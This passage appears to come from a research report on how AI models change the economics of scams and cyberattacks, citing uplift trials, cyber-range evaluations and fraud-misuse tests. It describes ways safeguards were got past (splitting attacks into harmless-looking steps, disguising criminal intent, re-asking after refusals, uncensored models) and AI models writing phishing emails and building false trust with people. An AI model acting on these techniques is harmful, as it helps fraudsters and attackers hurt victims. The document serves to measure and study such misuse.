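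The estimate uses $200, the median loss in Gartner's survey, because a few victims who exaggerate can distort the mean, which was $886. But a total is the number of victims multiplied by the mean, so if some victims really did lose large sums, using the median underestimates the total. Using the mean gives $270 million. The paper does say its estimate could be off by a factor of two or more.

Criminals can also do more harm while stealing less. In the crowded trade, the amount stolen fell by a third while effort rose by a third. If the number of emails rises in proportion to effort, people receive a third more phishing. They spend more time checking messages, and banks and employers spend more on filters. Herley and Florêncio thought the loss of trust in email and online shopping mattered more than the stolen money. They pointed out that if only the stolen money mattered, governments could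 reduce the harm by encouraging everyone to take up phishing.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Mass phishing is a scalable attack, meaning that reaching twice as many people costs far less than twice as much. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* expresses this as C(2N) ≪ 2C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. The cost of a targeted attack grows in proportion to the number of targets, because each target takes separate work.

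Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) uses the distinction between targeted and scalable attacks to explain why most people escape harm despite careless security. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people than a scalable one, so each victim has to be worth much more than average, and the attacker has to be able to identify such victims. Because wealth is concentrated in a small minority, it makes sense for a targeted attacker to ignore nearly everyone else.

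Many attacks that would work on one person are therefore unprofitable at scale. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of using a dog's name to get into its owner's bank account. This might occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

AI models can bring the cost of a targeted scam closer to that of a mass email, which makes less wealthy people worth targeting. Suppose a scam takes three hours of research and conversation at $10 an hour and succeeds 1% of the time. The fraudster spends $3,000 for each success, so only fairly wealthy targets are worth pursuing. If an AI model does the same work for 30 cents, each success costs $30, and someone with a few hundred dollars in the bank becomes a reasonable target.

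### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

In the Nigerian scam, the scammer sends an email promising a share of a fortune, then asks for fees to release it. Of the emails catalogued on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that mentioning Nigeria helps the scammer, even though the country's name is so closely associated with scams.

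Sending the first scam email takes almost no work, but each reply starts a long correspondence that someone has to conduct by hand. Most of that work goes to people who take up hours of the scammer's time and then back out. An absurd story drives these people away at the start, so the few who still answer are unusually likely to pay.

In an invented example, a believable email gets 1,000 replies, and 12 of those people eventually pay $1,000 each. An absurd one gets 100 replies, and 8 people pay.

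| Cost of following up each reply | Profit from the believable email | Profit from the absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$8,000 | $6,000 |
| $1 | $11,000 | $7,900 |

When each reply costs a scammer $20 to handle, a believable email loses money even though it finds more victims. Below about $4.44 a reply, it becomes a better choice than an implausible one. If AI models make the correspondence cheap enough, scammers will no longer have a reason to write implausible emails, and more cautious people will become worth pursuing.

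Herley works through a more general version in which the attacker scores each person on how likely they are to pay and pursues only those above a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on the cost of an attempt, the gain from a success, and the share of the population who would pay if pursued. In one of his examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of an attempt. When 10% of people would pay, the attacker should pursue about 82% of those who would pay. When only 1% would pay, they are too hard to pick out reliably, so the attacker pursues just 34% of them and the number of victims falls 24-fold.

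By the same formula, if an attempt costs a tenth as much, the attacker in the 1% case would again pursue roughly 80% of the people who would pay. Cheap conversation therefore removes much of the protection that most people got from being hard to tell apart from those who would never pay.

It would also weaken Herley's recommended defence of wasting scammers' time with fake victims, which works only as long as that time is valuable.

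How much a fraudster saves by using an AI model depends on what conversations with victims cost before. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), organised groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficked people to do the work. These scams were the largest source of reported losses to Americans in 2025, at $7.2 billion. Some gangs could therefore already hold long conversations cheaply, so AI would save them less than it would save a lone fraudster with no staff. Researchers have run experiments to test how well AI models perform in these conversations.

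### Tailoring the crime to each victim

Similar reasoning applies to hacking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

Criminals have had to choose between attacking many people and tailoring the attack to each victim. A ransomware gang makes the same demand of everyone because nobody has time to search a million computers for whatever each owner would pay most to protect. Criminals also concentrate on popular software, because finding a flaw takes a lot of work however few people use the program. AI models could relax both limits.

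To test whether a model could tailor blackmail to each victim, researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave the model each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. Without any hint, it identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. The evidence was spread over many messages, so a keyword search would probably have missed it.

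They also searched the emails for passwords. An AI model found more than 600, and over 95% of its findings were correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. But the conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The extra expense paid off only if a stolen password was worth more than about 40 cents. Searching the whole collection for blackmail material would have cost several thousand dollars with the one model that did it reliably.

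To test unpopular software, the researchers took 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. A model flagged 54 as vulnerable, and manual checks confirmed 19, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. Suppose an attacker could make $500 from a flaw, at 50 cents from each of 1,000 users. The attacker would lose $500 if finding the flaw took $1,000 of human work, but would make $410 if finding it cost $90. These figures leave out the cost of checking the findings and building a working attack, which the researchers found the model could not yet do by itself.

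Carlini and colleagues concluded that many of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely in May 2025, but would become profitable as prices fell. Models have since become much cheaper and much more capable, so the measured costs are best treated as upper limits. The model's mistakes offer little protection, because a criminal whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only about 10% of the value.

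The scenario involves a capable criminal group that already has a way into the victim's computer, or the skill to find one. In this case, AI increases what existing criminals earn from each victim but doesn't necessarily bring in new criminals.

### Getting the money out

A criminal with a stolen bank password still has to get the money out, and banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who accept these transfers and send the money on by a method that cannot be reversed, sometimes without knowing where it came from. Herley says a mule is good for only one or two thefts before the transfers start to bounce. He concludes that the supply of mules is what limits password theft, and that this explains why stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balance in the account.

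Suppose a gang has 10,000 working passwords and 50 money mules (people who move stolen money), each of whom can be used for two thefts. The gang can carry out 100 thefts. If an AI model helps it collect 30,000 passwords, it can still carry out only 100, because it has no more mules. The extra passwords would mostly lower the price of passwords.

One American case shows how quickly fraudsters can lose the use of a bank account. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to what appeared to be a title company. The FBI had the receiving account frozen and learned that its owner was the victim of another scam, who had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The next month, fraudsters tricked a city government in Oregon into sending over $6 million to the same account. The bank recognised the account, and the city was able to recall the money.

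The FBI attempted 3,900 such freezes in 2025 and stopped 58% of the $1.16 billion involved. In these cases somebody reported the fraud quickly, and the $1.16 billion was only about 6% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. In Britain, banks and the police disrupted 12,438 money mules in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects figures from banks and card companies.

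Scammers can get around this bottleneck by persuading victims to send the money themselves, preferably in cryptocurrency, where no bank can reverse the payment. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half of the total. The thieves still have to convert the proceeds into ordinary money without being traced, but they don't need a new mule for every theft or two. This kind of fraud is limited by how many victims scammers can persuade, and AI models can help with the persuading.

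AI may also help criminals open the accounts they use to move stolen money. In a foreword to the British report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud-detection software, write that criminals use faked video and invented identities to get past the checks. They don't say how often this succeeds. If it became routine, gangs would need fewer human mules. For now, cashing out probably remains the main limit on fraud with stolen passwords and card numbers, and is a weaker limit on scams where the victim makes the payment.

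### What the reported losses show

Both the American and the British series go back about a decade.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | All UK payment fraud | UK card fraud losses | UK card fraud cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (FBI), 2016 (UK) | About $1bn | No comparable figure | £618m | 1.82m |
| 2020 | $4.2bn | £1,205m | £574m | 2.84m |
| 2021 | $6.9bn | £1,314m | £525m | 2.82m |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | £1,212m | £556m | 2.73m |
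| 2023 | $12.5bn | £1,168m | £551m | 2.69m |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | £1,228m | £593m | 3.41m |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | £1,280m | £595m | 3.78m |

Losses reported to the FBI grew about 20-fold in ten years, while complaints rose from 288,000 to just over a million. British losses, by contrast, have hardly changed since 2020 and would have fallen if adjusted for inflation.

British card fraud resembles the crowded trade in the model. Between 2016 and 2025 the number of cases doubled, while the total stolen fell by 4% and the average loss fell from about £340 to £158. But UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to banks introducing one-time passcodes and other checks. Criminals get round these by tricking people into revealing the codes, but they steal less each time. Both explanations could be true, and these figures are not enough to tell them apart. Card spending also grew over the period, so the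 amount stolen fell by about a third as a share of spending.

Investment scammers in the United States do not seem to be competing for too few victims. From 2023 to 2025, complaints to the FBI about investment scams rose by 84% and losses by 89%, to $8.6 billion. The average loss barely changed, at just under $120,000. It would probably have dropped if scammers had been running out of victims with money. In Britain, losses to investment scams also rose, reaching a record £221.5 million in 2025.

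The model was originally about phishing, but the phishing figures moved in the opposite direction from its prediction. Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing fell from 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. This is weak evidence against the model, because complaints don't measure phishers' effort and many phishing attacks end in another crime, which the FBI may record under a different heading.

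The effect of AI is hard to see in any of these totals. Losses reported to the FBI had already grown about tenfold by 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Average growth then slowed from 57% a year between 2020 and 2022 to 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, so losses did not take off when chatbots arrived. The slowdown doesn't show that AI had no effect, though, because the earlier period includes the pandemic, when many people moved their spending online.

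The FBI now also counts complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of this. Many victims cannot tell whether a scammer used AI, so the true share is probably higher, although some people may blame AI wrongly.

The totals have more basic problems. The FBI's figures depend on people filing complaints, and CyberScoop notes that an unknown number never do. A campaign that encourages reporting would therefore raise the totals even if crime did not rise. The British figures come from banks' records, which makes them better for card fraud, but they count defrauded cards and accounts, so one person can appear twice. They leave out failed attempts and include money that banks later recovered. UK Finance also revises them, and has raised its figure for 2024 losses from £1.17 billion,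 reported in Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, to £1.23 billion.

Survey estimates of fraud losses can be very unreliable because one answer can greatly change the total. Herley and Florêncio describe an American identity theft survey in which one person claimed to have lost $485,000. The surveyors left the claim out because it didn't fit that person's other answers. Including it would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

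Neither the FBI nor UK Finance counts offenders. A single scam compound could be responsible for thousands of complaints. If losses double, there may be twice as many fraudsters, or the same number may each be stealing twice as much.

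## Can a beginner with an AI model carry out a cyberattack?

Experiments measure more directly than loss totals how much an AI model improves one person's abilities. In 2025, beginners using chatbots mostly failed to complete simulated cyberattacks. By April 2026, an AI agent could complete the same attacks in under an hour each, and the person running it didn't need to know how to hack.

### How an uplift study works

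An uplift study compares what people achieve with an AI model to what similar people achieve without one. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group with AI or a control group without it, and give both groups the same tasks. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't, and random assignment tends to even out those differences.

The result also depends on what the control group can use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the ability to cause harm that a model gives someone beyond what conventional tools provide. For cybercrime, those tools include rented kits, but a control group often gets only an ordinary internet connection, so a study can overstate the uplift.

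Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model by itself, so that researchers can compare a person alone, a person with AI, and AI alone. If the model does better alone than with a person, the person is making the results worse.

Researchers then have to decide what counts as success. Completing a whole attack is closest to real harm, but if hardly anyone manages it, researchers learn little from the trial. Counting completed steps gives them more information, although someone who gets halfway through an attack may have stolen nothing.

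A small trial can easily miss a real effect. A difference between groups is usually considered statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose an AI model doubles novices' chance of completing an attack, from 10% to 20%. A trial with 40 novices in each group would have about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 novices in each group.

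Small trials are even more likely to miss a model's effect when the task is very hard. If a model raises the chance of success from 0.5% to 2%, success becomes four times as likely, but a group of 40 people would gain less than one extra success on average. A finding of "no significant uplift" may therefore mean only that the trial was too small to detect any. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Three that found no clear uplift tested only 15 teams, 30 experts and 8 people, respectively.

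For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Several of the problems they describe would hide uplift. If people in the control group secretly use a chatbot, the two groups become more alike. Someone who has never used AI may get little from it at first and much more after six months of practice. Each study also covers only a few ways of causing harm, so finding no uplift for one of them doesn't rule out uplift in the others.

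Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers sometimes update a model in the middle of a study, and one researcher planning a cybersecurity experiment noticed that the same model had started refusing many more requests. Participants also know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. And because researchers can't recruit real attackers, they rely on student and professional volunteers, who neither risk prison nor keep what they steal.

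### What beginners achieved with chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run a trial on cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

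The challenges formed three attack chains, each a sequence of steps making up a complete attack. RAND generally found no significant uplift from AI in completing whole chains, at any skill level. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so a difference could hardly have appeared on them.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that AI helps novices more. Their caution is reasonable. If each group had about 40 novices, for example, the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be roughly 20 points either way, and the margin on the 13-point difference between the two gains would be wider.

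AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the model gave people some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, came to a similar conclusion from a case study of a beginner taking up capture-the-flag challenges. An AI agent made it easier to start by providing an overview and structure, but it also raised concerns about dependence on AI.

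Many would-be attackers presumably give up at the first unfamiliar command. A chatbot that gets them past that point could increase the number of people attempting attacks well before it increases the number who succeed.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. AI may also have affected who finished, so comparing only those people loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

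Guardrails hindered participants but didn't stop them. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request at least once, and 40% of those, or about one in five AI users, needed three or more follow-ups to get past a refusal.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested simpler attacks that a script kiddie might try. The researchers designed eight tasks, split each into steps that looked harmless individually, and gave the steps to ten AI models. The models rarely refused, even though they identified the danger in a separate evaluation, and most produced working code. A novice who knows how to break up a request may therefore meet fewer refusals than RAND's participants did.

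In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71 steps. They completed more steps than those without it in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis treated each task as a separate small experiment and combined the results. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues say eight tasks were probably too few for this method. Both analyses favored people with the code, and together they suggest a modest benefit of uncertain size.

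Some participants did tasks both with and without the code. Among them, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of that improvement may be due to chance. If the researchers ranked people by their unassisted results, some of the low scorers would just have been unlucky and would tend to do better on their next task anyway.

### From advice to action

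RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent normally used for programming, running on the publicly available Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge.

| | Trial with chatbots, 2025–26 | Re-test with agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | A participant, with or without AI | Claude Code |
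| What the person contributed | Questions, commands and judgement | Simple instructions, and help when a program froze |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |
| Cost of using the models | Not reported | Less than $20 for all the challenges together |

The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do things that fairly technical people using chatbots could not do the year before. Some beginners may find even the installation daunting, but a chatbot can help them with it.

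Someone using a chatbot has to run every command themselves. If an attack takes ten commands and a beginner gets each one right 80% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is about 11%.

An agent that makes mistakes just as often can do far better if it can detect them and try again. With up to three tries at each command, its chance of completing all ten is about 92%. A person can try again too, but each try takes longer, and a beginner may not understand the error message.

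Beginners used to have to wait for a skilled programmer to write a program that exploited a published software flaw. According to Sperisen and colleagues, the AI agent Claude Code can write and run such programs on demand, so it is reasonable to assume that beginners can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon.

The re-test had no novices and no control group, so it was not an uplift study. In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, it was close to a test of AI alone. The researchers knew that the challenges were solvable and could presumably recognize a frozen program. A beginner might give up too early, or believe an agent that wrongly reported success. In one hacking competition, agents helped experienced teams, but less-skilled teams got weaker results, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Still, Fadilpašić's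 *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (2026) reports that a hacker described as a newbie used agents to breach 14 companies.

The time and cost figures may also be slightly too low, because in one case a model used progress that another model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues think this could also happen in real attacks if the owner of a hacked system only partly repairs it.

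RAND changed both the form of the tool and the models inside it, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. The models had improved. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would have grown about 2.4-fold between August 2025, the date of the best models in the trial, and February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. The next models AISI tested were well above the trend.

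Either way, the trial's null result no longer describes the tools that people can get. It remains useful evidence about chatbots in 2025 and may help explain why fraud and hacking did not surge as soon as chatbots appeared. Researchers can't easily keep such results up to date, because they must recruit new people for each new model they test. Paskov and colleagues also warn against confusing how well people use AI today with how well they will use the same model after a few years of practice.

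Two biology studies also show the difference between giving advice and doing the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on written and computer-based problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI models often did even better working alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices did practical laboratory work over eight weeks. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The difference was not significant, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed either a large benefit or a large disadvantage. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate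 steps. Participants had to do the physical work themselves, whereas an AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack because most of it happens on computers.

### Harder targets

Capture-the-flag challenges are easier than real attacks because someone has planted a weakness for the player to find, nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. RAND recommends that future tests include defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

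AISI tests agents on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where an attack requires many connected steps. One of these, called The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's re-test, completed 16 steps on average. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, became the first to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

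An attacker can make up for some lack of skill by paying for more computing power. For example, a beginner who doesn't know how to help an agent that gets stuck can leave it running for longer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of the computing power a model used during an attack added roughly the same amount of progress, and that the gains did not level off within the range tested.

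Knowledge still helps. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents with different amounts of information about the target. Telling the agents which web addresses were vulnerable raised their average success rate on website attacks by about 12 percentage points, and further hints about the flaws added only about 3. For attacks that continued deeper into a network, a map of the network made no difference on average, but hints about specific flaws added about 13 points. An expert could often supply such hints, while a beginner would have to rely on the agent to find the same information.

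Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) similarly says that people who tested the strongest models in real environments found they might still need significant human expertise to work well. Real environments are harder to attack than a practice system with a known weakness. Two months later, researchers said that GPT-5.5 had carried out a full attack chain from a single prompt, according to Palmer's *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain* (2026).

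Ordinary security measures made a large difference in one test of AI agents. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether agents could keep their access to a computer after breaking in, running 128 tasks with the computer's built-in security controls off and then on. Turning the controls on cut success rates by 13 to 30 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. When a control blocked a command, agents mostly repeated it with small changes instead of trying another approach.

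*Synthetic APTs* (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on two simulated networks. One was a company network of about 20 machines with no internal barriers, and the attackers consistently compromised it. The other had about 15 machines in separate segments, so that access to one part did not give access to the rest. There the defenders won or reached a stalemate every time, even when attackers made more than 80,000 password guesses. The researchers attribute this to the network's layout, but they compared only two networks, which also differed in other ways.

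More recent models have beaten stronger defences. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network is better secured than The Last Ones and has no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

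AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. A beginner using the public version would have to get past them, which might be harder than it was for RAND's participants. Safeguards may also be stricter about an attack on a real company than about a practice challenge, which security students have a legitimate reason to attempt.

Someone who wants to avoid these safeguards can use an open-weight model. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that guardrails will fail in the long run because smaller, cheaper open models are just as good as the leading ones, and people will pass them around as they once did with hacking tools. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* only partly supports this, since it measured the best open-weight models as 4 to 7 months behind the best closed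 ones in mid-2026.

That delay is short, though. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks. A long run on a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. Safeguards hardly affected the tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again.

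So by summer 2026, people could use a model roughly comparable to one that had solved RAND's challenges, and no company could monitor its use or withdraw it. If the same gap holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could appear by about mid-2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps closed models have made since April 2026.

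### From a break-in to a paying crime

RAND's challenges end when the player finds the hidden text. A real criminal would still have to make money from the attack, for example by collecting a ransom. The tests also leave out the beginning of an attack. RAND's players receive a target they know is vulnerable, and AISI's ranges typically start after the attacker has gained access to the network.

Suppose a novice picks companies at random, and 10% of them have a flaw that an AI agent could exploit. The novice can exploit such a flaw 2% of the time without AI and 90% of the time with an agent, and makes money from 5% of successful break-ins. The agent then raises the chance of making money from each company from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 220.

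That is a 45-fold increase, but most attempts would still earn nothing. At $5 per attempt, though, the novice would spend about $1,100 on average for each company that paid, so a large enough ransom could make the attacks worthwhile.

This calculation assumes that the 5% chance is independent for each company. But the same weakness may stop the novice every time. Someone who doesn't know how to negotiate a ransom or convert it into ordinary money without being traced will probably fail with the two-hundredth company as well as the first. Trying more companies will then help much less, unless the novice learns from each failure or an AI model can supply the missing skill.

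A novice with an agent could get around this problem by selling the access to other criminals, as some groups already do, and leaving the ransom to the buyer. The novice would still need to find a buyer and persuade them that the access was real. None of these experiments tested that step, which depends more on trust between criminals than on computer skills.

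## Can more people now run scams and forge documents?

Scams and forgeries usually take less technical skill than hacking, but they take a lot of writing, talking and careful fakery. Tests suggest that AI models give fraudsters little information they could not have found elsewhere. The models are much more effective when they write directly to victims, and image models can now produce in seconds forgeries that once took some practice to make.

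### Asking a chatbot how to commit fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much 14 language models would help with romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to trick an employee into sending money.

The researchers at Britain's AISI wrote scripts of 12 prompts that followed a fraud through six stages, from planning and research on victims to avoiding detection and reaching more people. Each script had one version that openly stated the criminal purpose and another that hid it behind an excuse, such as preparing a talk on security.

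This produced 20,088 responses. Another AI model graded each one on two six-point scales, which the researchers had developed with law enforcement and policy experts.

| Grade | Material the fraudster could use | Share of responses | Information | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A refusal, or generic advice | 88.5% | A refusal, or what a basic web search would find | 67.5% |
| 3 | A draft that still needs work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
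| 4–6 | Ready to use, or a tool that does the work | 5.6% | Detailed guidance that is hard to find | 7.5% |

Two of the 14 were "uncensored" open-weight models, retrained to stop refusing requests. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses. The one that scored highest for usable material was a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on many home computers. Whether a model would answer therefore mattered more than how advanced it was. The retraining left some odd traces. For example, an uncensored model wrote backstories for fake dating profiles and reminded the user to be "authentic and honest".

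Hiding the criminal purpose of a request raised the grade for usable material by an average of 0.86 points, while simple jailbreaks made almost no difference. It also hardly mattered whether the user claimed to be an amateur or part of an organised group. Amateurs may still get less out of the same answer, because they are less able to finish a rough draft or notice bad advice.

The test probably understates what a persistent user could get, because the researchers fixed every prompt in advance and did not try the strongest jailbreaks. Their follow-up prompts asked for more detail but could not target the gaps in a particular answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The study did not cover images, audio or video, which may give fraudsters a different amount of help, as AISI notes in *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*. For the comparison with web search, experts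 judged what a search would have found rather than running one.

A more basic limitation is that fraudsters rarely lacked information. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone over weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. New workers received scripts to copy and paste. One survivor said that a replica investment website with its source code cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping site.

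These gangs needed labour. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust. A better test of AI is therefore whether it can hold the conversations that win a target's trust.

### Trying the messages on people

Three experiments measured how people respond to requests from an AI model. Gressel and colleagues ran one, Heiding and Lermen (2025) reported another in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported the third in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

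| | Heiding and Lermen | Gressel and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 108 older volunteers | 22 volunteers | 2,888 paid online participants |
| Contact | One to three emails | A week of WhatsApp messages | A text chat, typically 10 minutes |
| Request | Click a link | Install a harmless app | Give some of a £1 bonus to charity |
| Result with AI | 11% clicked | 46% complied | 21.3p more than without persuasion |
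| Result with a human | Not tested | 18% complied | 6.6p more than without persuasion |
| Cost per target | "Negligible", with no figure | Not reported | Not reported for AI; about £23 in pay for a 10-minute human chat |

#### Phishing emails

Heiding and Lermen recruited their volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, telling them only that the study was about emails. They used several AI models to write 268 phishing emails, and 12 people, about 11% of the volunteers, clicked on a link. That is about one email in 22. With so few clicks, the true share of similar people who would click could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

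The experiment cannot show that AI made phishing more effective, because no volunteers received emails written by a human scammer for comparison. A fraudster with a rented phishing kit might have done just as well. Clicking a link is also only the first step towards losing money. But the volunteers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual and less likely to click.

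The emails were easy to generate. Meta's model wrote one offering older people free coffee without objecting, even though the prompt stated that the goal was to "scam users for money". In a separate test of 240 requests to six models, Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one style of request, so a novice refused by one chatbot could switch to another.

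#### A week of friendship

In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, each participant chatted with two partners for seven days without knowing that one was an AI model. Both partners followed plans based on real scam playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install an app.

The percentages mean that about 10 of the 22 participants complied with the AI and 4 with the human. Gressel and colleagues describe the difference as significant, but that finding is fragile with so few participants. On a strict test for small samples, the difference would be significant only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI.

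Some participants may also have just preferred one app to the other, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better.

The evidence on trust is somewhat stronger. Participants rated the AI higher on a combined trust score and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called the conversation "almost addictive". However, participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real scammer first has to get a stranger to reply.

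Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had used an older Claude model and said that newer ones undergo more testing to reduce deception, as Gross reports in *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams*.

A beginner could not have reproduced this experiment with a chatbot alone, because the researchers had to build software that added typos, delayed replies, kept track of earlier conversations and resumed contact after a long silence. An AI coding agent could probably now write much of that software for someone who cannot program.

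From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam gang insiders how the gangs used AI. All of them said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate and polish messages and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, partly because trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

The gangs also kept their most skilled people for the final stage, when the victim sends money. A lone beginner who automated the friendly conversation would still have to run a fake investment platform and deal with the victim's doubts at that stage.

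#### Raising real money

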